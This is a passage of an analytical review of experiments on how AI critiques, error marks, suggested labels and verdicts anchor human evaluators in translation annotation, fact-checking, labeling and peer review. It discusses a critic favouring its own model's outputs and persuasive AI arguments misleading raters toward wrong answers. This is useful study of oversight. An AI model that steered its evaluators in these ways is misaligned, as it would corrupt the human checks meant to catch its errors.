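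Two annotators can agree because they are both right or because they both followed the same marks. Suppose the AI marks one clumsy phrase in a segment but misses that the translation dropped a "not". Two annotators who check only the marked phrase will both score the segment around 85, so they will agree closely on a score that is wrong. Without the marks, one of them might have caught the missing "not" and scored the segment 40. That would have lowered their agreement but improved the evaluation.

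Zouhar and colleagues also measured how reliably a small sample of segments ranks the translation systems in the same order as the full set. With ten segments, GPT-4's marks alone got 85.7% of the comparisons between systems right, and unaided annotators' scores got 81.9%. The researchers point out that GPT-4 does well here only because it works like a single annotator, so its marks don't reflect any disagreement between annotators.

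The unaided figure of 0.376 may also be unfairly low, because it seems to compare the eight bilingual speakers with the ten translators, two groups with very different marking habits. These correlations are also rather unstable. When some unaided annotators repeated their work two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.222, which is lower than the correlation between different annotators.

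A better test is to compare the scores with those of people who never saw the AI's marks, such as WMT's MQM professionals. Scores from annotators with AI marks correlated with the professionals' scores at 0.29, compared with 0.24 for unaided annotators. If the extra agreement had come only from shared mistakes, this correlation shouldn't have risen.

The size of the rise is about right, too. In the standard theory of measurement, when scores become less noisy and nothing else changes, their correlation with an outside standard grows with the square root of their agreement:

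0.24 × √(0.533 / 0.376) ≈ 0.29

This is only a rough check, because the researchers used one kind of correlation for agreement between annotators and another for the comparison with the professionals. But it suggests that much of the extra agreement was real improvement. The AI's marks may still have anchored the annotators. If the marks point to real errors often enough, annotators who follow them will both agree more with each other and be more accurate.

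When the critic is biased, annotators who follow it agree more with each other but score less accurately. One of the 13 sets of translations came from GPT-4, the model that also marked the errors. Both the critic alone and the annotators who used its marks ranked that set first, whereas WMT's MQM professionals ranked the human translation clearly first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the critic's model. The ranking doesn't prove this bias, since an older WMT evaluation that used scores without AI marks didn't rank the human translation first either. Hiring more annotators would not remove such a bias if they all started from the same marks.

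### Professionals who add more than the AI marked

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Google with very different results. Eighteen professional translators who regularly do MQM work first annotated English–German and Chinese–English news translations from scratch. Later they edited existing marks, which could be their own, another annotator's or an AI's, without knowing where the marks came from. The AI marks came from either the GPT-4 critic that Zouhar and colleagues used or a version of Google's Gemini trained for the task.

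Annotators deleted 25% to 30% of the AI's marks, changed about a quarter and kept just under half as they were. They also added marks of their own, equal to 174% of the AI's count for Chinese–English and 202% for English–German. In the earlier experiment, Zouhar's annotators added only about 25% of the AI's count, judging by the published breakdown of their edits.

How far people search beyond a list probably depends on how much they would have found without it. The two groups had different standards. Riley's annotators found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI when they worked from scratch, so its list must have looked incomplete to them. Zouhar's first unaided group found less than a third as many errors as the AI, so its list may have looked more than complete to similar annotators. Developers may have narrowed their search for the same reason, since GPT-4's code reviews listed more problems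 than an unaided developer typically reported.

Riley and colleagues don't compare the final number of errors with and without AI marks, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. For Chinese–English, annotators kept or changed 71% of the AI's marks and added new ones equal to 174% of the AI's original count, for a total of 245%. The other totals below are calculated the same way.

| Total errors, with the AI's own count as 100 | Chinese–English | English–German |
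|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 270 | 270 |
| After editing the AI's marks | 245 | 277 |
| After editing their own earlier marks | 322 | 353 |
| After editing another annotator's marks | 362 | 361 |

With the AI's marks, annotators ended up with roughly as many errors in total as when they worked from scratch, 9% fewer for Chinese–English and 3% more for English–German. This makes it unlikely that the marks severely narrowed what annotators noticed. But the totals could conceal some narrowing if the AI marked errors that annotators would have missed. If they would have found only half of the AI's valid marks on their own, they added about 26% fewer other errors than expected for Chinese–English and 13% fewer for English–German. If they would have found all the valid marks, the shortfall is 13% for Chinese–English and zero for English–German.

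These figures are averages over annotators, so multiplying and adding them is imprecise. A larger problem is that everyone who edited the AI's marks had already annotated the same translations from scratch. They may have remembered some of the errors, which would have made the AI's list less likely to narrow their search. Annotators who see a translation for the first time might add fewer marks of their own.

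The bottom half of the table shows how much the starting list affects the number of errors annotators mark. When annotators reviewed their own marks, they added 30% to 41% more and deleted only about a tenth, so they had evidently missed some errors the first time. Yet when they started from the AI's shorter list, they ended up with only about as many marks as they had first made on their own. Editing the AI's marks took nearly as long as working from scratch, so they may have stopped because they had used up the time they normally spend on a translation.

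Riley and colleagues also tested whether the AI's marks improved annotation quality. As their standard, they used annotations that people had built up from human marks only. Annotators who edited AI marks generally agreed with this standard more than annotators who worked from scratch did, and in the one exception the two groups tied. Since the standard contained no AI marks, annotators following the same AI list can't easily explain the gain.

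### False marks that annotators keep

Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair to see whether annotators trust existing marks too much. They picked random passages of one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked, and labelled them as major errors. They mixed these with the real marks of the most thorough human annotator, so the test measures trust in marks of unknown origin rather than trust in an AI's marks.

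Annotators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected almost none. But individual annotators differed widely. The median annotator kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other, while one English–German annotator kept 78.8%.

That annotator would do a lot of damage in a real evaluation, because MQM's formula deducts 5 points from the translation's score for every false major error. A low average acceptance rate also isn't very reassuring, because most of these professionals checked the marks they were given, but a few seem to have barely checked them. Zouhar's 84% acceptance rate could likewise describe a uniformly careful group or a mixture of careful and careless people.

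### What WMT uses

WMT has not adopted marks made in advance for its main evaluation, as far as its published protocols show. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary ESA for 14 language pairs and ordinary MQM for two, without AI marks. Several of the campaign's organisers had helped to develop the AI-assisted protocol or test similar ones, so they knew of the option.

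They don't say why they chose not to use it. One likely reason is that WMT also uses its human annotations to test automatic methods of evaluating translations. Zouhar and colleagues had warned against using AI marks for that purpose, because the results would favour the method that supplied the marks.

The 2025 campaign also stopped using planted checks like the squirrels because they were costly and unreliable. Instead, all annotators for a language completed one identical task so that the organisers could compare them. Their agreement ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Neither annotation speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

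The Arabic figure is another reason not to treat agreement as a measure of accuracy. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and nine of the 19 systems averaged below 4 out of 100. When so many translations fail for one obvious reason, annotators can agree almost perfectly without examining the finer errors.

WMT (2026) announced that it would change the protocol for 2026 to show annotators competing translations together. WMT calls the new protocol cESA, short for contrastive ESA, on a companion page (WMT, 2026). Neither page mentions AI marks. Annotators can use an error they find in one translation as a hint when checking the others.

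In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared showing professional English-to-Japanese translators one translation at a time with showing them three at once. Showing three cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and improved agreement between annotators. Annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The lower count does not support the researchers' expectation that finding a mistake in one translation would help people find mistakes in the next. Annotators may have marked fewer doubtful errors, or they may have read each translation less closely.

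Neighbouring translations had only a small effect on scores. On average, a translation scored about half a point lower when it appeared next to stronger ones, which is roughly a tenth of the gap between the groups with and without AI marks in the 2024 experiment.

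## Fact-checking and labeling: the effect of showing a verdict and its tone

Some experiments show people the AI's verdict and measure how far they follow it, whereas the translators who worked with AI error marks never saw a score from the AI. The most detailed of these experiments is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which an AI assistant checked factual claims and separate groups of people saw different parts of its report.

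### Ten versions of a fact-check

Raters recruited online judged the accuracy of individual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. One sentence, for example, stated that certain nutrients fertilise algae. Raters could search the web. Trained fact-checkers had already established the right answer by a majority vote of three.

The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini model. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes as evidence, explained what the evidence implied about each claim, and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. DeepMind ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common judgment. DeepMind measured the assistant's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this judgment.

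The main results cover 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of them, compared with 87.7% of the full set of 1,918. DeepMind focused on these sentences because people did better than the assistant on them. A company could let the assistant judge the other sentences alone and send only these to people.

One group worked unaided. Two groups saw only the assistant's research: one saw the search results, and the other saw the selected evidence as well. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, judgment and confidence. The last group saw a debate, meaning two full reports that argued for opposite judgments. Each group had about 70 people, and nobody was in more than one.

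| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no judgment | – | higher | about 53–57% |
| Judgment alone | – | higher | about 53–57% |
| Judgment and confidence | – | higher | about 53% |
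| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | – | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. The remaining "about" figures are rough conversions of the researchers' regression results.

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgment together did worse than chance when the assistant was wrong, even though they had been warned in several places that the report could mislead them. The judgment also came with a note that it could be incorrect.

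Results on these sentences were roughly ten points lower when the judgment was added to the same evidence and reasoning. This is fairly good but imperfect evidence of verdict anchoring. The supporting material was of the same kind in both conditions, but the groups were different people and the reasoning often reveals the judgment. The experiment also can't be used to calculate an anchoring index, which requires different verdicts on the same sentence.

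The researchers conclude that people rely too much on a judgment when something else accompanies it. That may be right, but the data don't show that showing a judgment alone is safe. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for judgment with confidence (p = 0.042) and not for judgment alone, but the two estimated accuracies are close. Adding an argument reduced accuracy much more.

An argument may mislead raters more than a bare verdict because it gives them a reason to abandon what they found themselves. DeepMind's procedure probably also made the arguments more persuasive. It showed raters the run that a model trained on human preferences scored highest among all those that reached the chosen judgment. When the judgment was wrong, raters therefore saw one of the more appealing arguments for it.

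### What hiding the verdict costs

Search results with evidence were the only version that helped raters when the assistant was right without hurting them when it was wrong, and the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. But raters who saw only the evidence correctly rated 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 86% for raters who also saw the reasoning and judgment. Hiding the conclusions lowered accuracy by about 7 points on these sentences and avoided a loss of about 19 points on the sentences the assistant had misjudged.

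Which version is better depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right with probability *p*, and the two effects stay the same size, the versions break even when

*p* × 6.7 = (1 − *p*) × 19

which gives *p* = 0.74. On these 280 sentences the assistant was well below that. On the full set it was well above, and DeepMind did find that some of the fuller versions beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. However, the assistant working alone beat even the assisted raters on those sentences. So the cases in which people benefit most from a verdict are largely cases in which their judgment adds little to the AI's.

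Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, that a promising average gain in accuracy can hide raters doing worse than they would alone whenever the model is wrong. In the later results, the version with evidence, reasoning and judgment looks harmless if judged only by average accuracy, which was 69.8% against 67.3% unaided.

But raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgment shared more of its errors. Out of 100 ratings, unaided raters made about 33 errors, about 15 of them on sentences the assistant also got wrong. Raters who saw all three kinds of help made about 30 errors, about 22 of them on such sentences. Those who saw only the evidence made about 27, 14 of them on such sentences. Shared errors are more serious for training because extra raters won't cancel them out. When DeepMind collected more ratings from people who saw only the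 evidence, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%, so many of the errors in that condition did cancel.

The debate produced neither the harm nor the benefit. Raters may have ignored it, since it was twice as long as the next longest version and the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides. Showing two answers doesn't reliably prevent anchoring either. When Xu and colleagues gave people a model's two most likely answers, people tended to anchor on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

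### Bonuses and practice

DeepMind also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the assistant had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they evidently could try harder. But raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgment still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, paying people for accuracy didn't remove the anchoring effect either.

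Haste doesn't explain the results well. Every version of the assistant's report made people slower, including the versions that misled them.

In a later round, many of the raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full report with confidence now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0%, while the version without confidence had no significant effect. The assistant was right about 60% of the time, so following it does more harm to the accuracy of raters who are right more often on their own. Companies that test a critique on newly hired raters may therefore find that the result no longer holds a few months later.

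### Research that starts from a verdict

DeepMind's evidence-only raters read the quotes without knowing what the assistant had concluded. Evidence may have a different effect on someone who already knows the conclusion. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability, revised it after seeing GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right on about 75% of the questions.

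Participants became more confident in a wrong answer after seeing the model give it, and more confident still after researching it. Their written explanations suggest this was because many looked for evidence that contradicted the model, found nothing that clearly did, and took this as support. One participant reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and considered the answer certain.

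Half of the participants also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored no better than the other half (73% against 74%). Domain experts reviewed the questions for items the model had answered wrongly and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An evaluator who mainly investigates what the critic suggests has the same problem.

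Research was of some use. Participants moved towards the model less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference. The questions were far outside most participants' knowledge, and evaluators who know their subject may do better.

A verdict can also make people less willing to leave a question open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice suspended judgment 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. People who could consult an AI almost never suspended judgment. In another study, which asked 812 people difficult questions about films, AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. "Can't tell" is sometimes the right rating for an evaluator to give, and it shows developers where the work needs a specialist.

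### Suggested labels for subjective text

A fact-check has a right answer, so researchers can tell whether people moved towards the truth or away from it, but many labeling tasks have no agreed answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from recorded community conversations and chose the themes that applied to each. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during COVID-19, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

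A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4 below the excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI. A fourth group saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test of the list without the note with suggestions from another model, Llama, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

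A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing the suggestions and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they reported more confidence in their answers. They did no worse on simple test questions, so they were still reading.

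Part of the jump comes from the majority vote. Suppose each of five annotators independently chooses a given label with a probability of 45%. A majority of at least three will then choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's probability to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. A 25-point shift per person becomes a 43-point shift in the final data. Real annotators and labels vary more, so the match with the observed figures is partly luck. But the example shows that a majority vote, which normally protects against individual mistakes, can magnify an influence that all the annotators share.

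In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motivations, applied to 4 of 200 excerpts. When labelers saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, they applied it to 19, which tied it for second place. A health department using the assisted labels would get a different picture of why people in the community chose to be vaccinated.

It isn't clear whether annotators label better with or without suggestions. Someone who has to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some that apply, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. Agreement between unaided annotators was only low to moderate, so their majority vote isn't a dependable standard. Community workers had created the New York labels and applied them to the conversations, so it would help to compare both sets of crowd labels with theirs. It would also help to suggest some labels at random and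 measure how often annotators accept them.

### Testing a model on labels it suggested

Developers often test models against human labels, which they treat as correct. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure that is 1 when a model assigns a label to exactly the same excerpts as people do and 0 when there is no overlap. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its output was the same in both tests. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

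The effect could also distort a comparison between models. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost equally against labels that people chose unaided. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's own labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62. If a developer tested both models on labels that people had chosen with GPT-4's help, Llama would probably score near or below 0.62 and GPT-4 would score 0.79, so GPT-4 would look clearly better. The AI-assisted translation ranking, which put GPT-4's own translations first, may have had a similar cause.

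Training on assisted labels would also pass GPT-4's usage on to the next model, in data marked as human judgment.

The participants were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists might resist the suggestions more. But the suggestions had this effect even though they were only labels, with no reasons given.

### Hedged and confident wording

Several experiments have varied how certain a verdict sounds while keeping the answer the same. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most couldn't have answered from memory. One group had no AI, and the others saw AI answers, four right and four wrong.

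In one AI group, no answer contained a hedge. In another, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| People's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
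| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy people lost by following wrong answers. They also made people reject some right answers, which is the same trade-off as hiding the verdict. People were more likely to search the web themselves after a first-person hedge, so part of the benefit probably came from checking.

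The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones. Only the first-person group agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges. But within the groups, a hedge on a particular answer significantly reduced agreement only when it was impersonal (from 84.7% to 70.9%). When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group was also right more often than the no-hedge group. Perhaps seeing a few first-person hedges made people more careful with everything the AI told them.

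Whether hedges help depends on where they appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people could accept or reject what an AI contributed at each turn. When the researchers put hedges on all the incorrect turns and no others, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 31% of them landed on correct turns. Acceptance then fell about as much for correct turns as for incorrect ones, and neither change was significant. A critic that also hedges when it is right may just make evaluators more sceptical of it in general.

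Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" 0% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I am certain it's" 96%. All the published figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, too few to rank similar phrases reliably. The effect on people's own confidence seems smaller. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

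All of these experiments tested answers or advice, not critiques of someone's work. Their results probably apply best to a single point in a critique. "This function will crash on empty input" sounds more certain than "this function might crash on empty input", and an evaluator who can't easily test the claim has to decide how far to trust the critic. Confident wording should then lead evaluators to accept more false points as well as more valid ones. The effect should be weaker for points that take seconds to check, such as a wrong date. The experiments are much less useful for predicting overall scores, because participants accepted or rejected one answer at a time and never had to weigh several flaws.

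### Harsh and mild wording

Harshness is different from confidence, since a critic can be certain that a flaw is trivial or only suspect a disastrous one. The classic experiment on harshness is Teresa Amabile's "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983). Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) recounts that Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews to be either negative or positive, then asked people about the reviewers. Participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent. They also found them less likeable, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

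This experiment used critiques of work, but people judged the reviewers rather than the books. Amabile also changed the verdict along with the tone, so the result doesn't show the effect of harsh wording alone. It does suggest that harshness could affect scores, because evaluators who think a severe critic is more intelligent may give its verdict more weight. It is an open question whether that happens with an AI critic, whose severity may come from a line in its instructions.

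Recent experiments on the tone of AI feedback have mostly studied the people who wrote the work. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) tested how adding a positive summary below harsh AI criticism of people's cover letters affected how the writers took the feedback and revised. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own writing after feedback from an AI that was either objective or flattering to different degrees. Writers with the objective AI added more words (about 15 on average, against 7 to 9 in the other groups), but the quality of the final writing didn't differ significantly.

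Neither result transfers easily to evaluators, because writers have feelings about their own work and decide what to change, while evaluators score someone else's work. An evaluator might ignore an insult that would discourage the writer, or might take it as information about how bad the work is.

No published experiment seems to have given evaluators the same list of flaws in harsh and mild wording and compared their scores. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) prepared similar material for fact-checks by having a model rewrite a neutral response with hedges or with words like "undoubtedly", without changing the content. In a critique, adding "inexcusably" to "the summary omits the two injured workers" makes the wording harsher but also adds a claim that the flaw is serious. Experimenters would therefore have to state each flaw's severity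 explicitly and keep it the same in both versions.

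## Peer review with AI-written reviews

A scientific paper usually gets several reviewers, who each write a critique and give a score. A more senior scientist then weighs their reviews. An AI review can steer both the reviewers and the senior scientist, and it can steer all of a paper's reviewers in the same direction.

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

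### Who saw the AI review, and when

The AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no scores or recommendations, a rule stated in AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). This removes the most obvious anchor for human scores, but readers may still guess the AI's verdict from the text, as they often could from the reasoning in DeepMind's fact-checks.

Reviewing had two phases. In the first, two people reviewed each paper, and senior committee members recommended which to reject straight away. The remaining papers got more reviewers, a response from the authors and a discussion. Under AAAI's instructions, reviewers could see the AI review only once the paper had been rejected or the authors were about to respond. AAAI also planned to hide the first-phase reviews from second-phase reviewers until they had submitted their own. So the official AI review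 couldn't have narrowed what people looked for when they first read a paper, but they could revise their reviews and ratings after seeing it.

Senior committee members could see the AI review as soon as it was generated. When they recommended early rejections, they typically had two human reviews with ratings and one AI review without ratings. Authors whose papers were rejected at this stage could not respond. If the pilot influenced anyone's judgment, the effect is likely to appear in these early rejections. Later, senior members also received an AI-written summary of where the reviews agreed and differed.

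### What the survey can't show

The survey drew 5,834 responses, but roughly two thirds were about human reviews. Of the 2,009 about AI reviews, 575 came from authors and 1,434 from reviewers and senior committee members.

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Nearly half of the committee respondents said the AI review had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

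None of this shows that reviewers judged independently. A reviewer who adopted every point in the AI review would presumably call it useful too.

Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. This is mildly reassuring, but people chose whether to answer, and the developers in Spadini's study were poor judges of how much a comment had influenced them. Reviewers also got the questionnaire along with the AI review. For papers rejected in the first phase, the decision had already been made, and for the others the discussion hadn't started, so many people may have answered before the AI review could change their rating.

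The pilot had no comparison group, because every paper in full review got an AI review. Biswas and colleagues don't report how ratings changed after reviewers saw the AI review. Any change would be hard to attribute to it, because the other reviews appeared at the same time and the authors' responses soon followed. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers would have given AAAI about 2,300 papers for comparison.

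Biswas and colleagues measured critic recall by using a model to plant 783 flaws in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. Their system caught 64% of the flaws, while a review generated from a single request caught 43%. The system caught 76% of the flaws in technical correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which includes how a paper relates to earlier work. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance flaws on its own, so the final review left out some flaws that the system had already found.

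Survey respondents noticed the same weakness. Their most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

### Four ratings from one critique

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, by Hanrui Wang and colleagues, describes a much smaller exercise that recorded scores. They picked a paper that ICLR, another AI conference, had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique of it without a rating, and four researchers rated the paper after reading the critique. All four could also open the paper, but only two did.

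The four gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 is a clear rejection, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a clear acceptance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored everyone near the borderline by listing so many strengths and weaknesses.

That is plausible, but they had chosen the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. Two of the original ratings were already in the middle. If each new reviewer had a 50% chance of giving a rating of 5 or 6, all four would do so one time in 16.

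The two people who never opened the paper had only the critique to go on, so their similar ratings (5 and 6) are unsurprising. Sharing a critique risks people rating a paper without reading it, but this differs from anchoring in someone who has read the work. Both people who opened the paper gave it a 5, which could mean that the critique anchored them or that the paper deserved a 5.

Another result counts against verdict anchoring. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the paper from the critique it had written, it gave an 8. If the critique implied that rating, the human readers didn't follow it.

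A better test would give two groups different but equally sound critiques of the same paper and compare the groups' ratings. Agreement within a single group is ambiguous, as it was among the translators who shared the AI's marks.

### Separating the critique from the decision

Wang and colleagues argue that whoever writes a critique shouldn't also decide how much it counts. They propose two tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people note where they agree or disagree with it and what important points are missing before they form their own judgment. In the other, people write the critiques. An AI then works out which rating fits each critique and checks whether its claims are supported, correctly interpreted and serious enough to affect the decision. A chair makes the decision after seeing the results of both tracks.

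The exercise with the four readers tested the first track. In the second, ChatGPT read the original reviewers' critiques without their ratings. It inferred a 6 for a reviewer who had given a 3, and an 8 for one who had given a 6. This comparison could expose reviewers whose scores are harsher than their reasons justify, but the AI's higher scores could also reflect its own leniency. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers gave ICLR papers average scores of 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude), compared with 4.3 from people.

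The first track protects against verdict anchoring better than against narrowing. People can't be pulled towards a score they haven't seen, but they still start from the AI's list. Asking them what is missing only helps if they read the paper, and the exercise didn't require that. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing, which Wang and colleagues count in its favour, but two of them skipped the paper and would be expected to find it easier. The chair who made the final decision didn't open the paper either.

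### Sticking to one's own first score

AAAI's reviewers had already chosen a rating when they first saw the AI review. That might protect them from its influence if people tend to stick to their first score, as many authors suspect when their responses to reviewers change nothing.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with 108 researchers, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023). One group reviewed a flawed version of a paper, then saw a correction and could revise their scores. The control group saw only the corrected version. If the first group had stayed too close to their initial scores, their revised scores should have been lower than the control group's.

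The flaw had lowered the first group's initial scores, but their revised scores were about the same as the control group's, and the trial found no significant evidence of anchoring. Wang and colleagues cite this trial when they write that early judgments may anchor later evaluation, although its result suggests otherwise. The trial doesn't rule out a small effect, because the flaw lowered the initial overall scores only modestly, leaving little difference for anchoring to preserve.

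The trial also provides little evidence about anchoring on a critic. Reviewers know why they gave their own first score, so they know what to take back when the authors fix the flaw behind it, but they have to guess how much of someone else's verdict rested on a point that turned out to be wrong. And if reviewers revise as readily as they seemed to in the trial, scoring a paper before reading a mistaken AI review may not protect them much from it.

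Reviewers who follow the same AI critic make the same mistakes, while those who stick to their own first scores at least tend to make different ones.

### Why more reviewers help less

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly so that one can catch what another misses. This works less well when the reviewers all see the same critique. The table below uses the invented values from the earlier worked example. Reviewers find 50% of flaws unaided, the critic flags 60%, and reviewers who see the critique accept 90% of the flagged flaws and find 10% of the unflagged ones.

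| Share of flaws that at least one reviewer reports | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 50% | 88% |
| All read the same critique | 58% | 71% |
| Each reads a different, unrelated critique | 58% | 93% |

The same critique that helps a single reviewer find more flaws causes a panel of three to find fewer. When the critique flags 60 of every 100 flaws, the panel reports nearly all of those 60 but only about 11 of the other 40. The critique would have to flag about 83% of the flaws for the panel to match three unaided reviewers, compared with 50% for a single reviewer to match one unaided reviewer.

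The example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that narrowing is strong, and that the reviewers are quite good. If each reviewer found only 20% of flaws unaided, three of them would together report 49%, and the shared critique would still be a clear improvement.

Giving each reviewer a different AI review would help only if those reviews differed enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Across pairs of AI reviewers (built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro), 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms were similar, compared with only 3% across pairs of human reviewers.

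Part of this gap comes from review length. If two reviewers each make four points and have one in common, one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or about 6%. If they each make eight points and have two in common, they still share a quarter of their points, but only 2 of the 64 pairs match, or about 3%. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points, while AI reviews averaged 4.2 because the researchers capped them at five. The difference in length accounts for roughly a factor of two, so after correcting for it, AI reviewers would still overlap about three times as much as people.

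The overlap also limits how much a second or third AI reviewer adds. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that human reviewers had raised, and three together raised 46%. If the three had been independent, and all points equally easy to find, they would have raised 61%.

The three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of the papers that people criticised, but often for different reasons. A reviewer who follows an AI critique may therefore look for the wrong problem in a figure that deserves scrutiny.

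A single AI review alongside human ones looks much better in these data. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart, and experts judged 82% of those to be correct. An AI and a human reviewer also overlapped only slightly more than two human reviewers did. But the human reviewers hadn't read the AI reviews, so the study shows how much an AI review can add to a panel but not how much less reviewers contribute after reading one.

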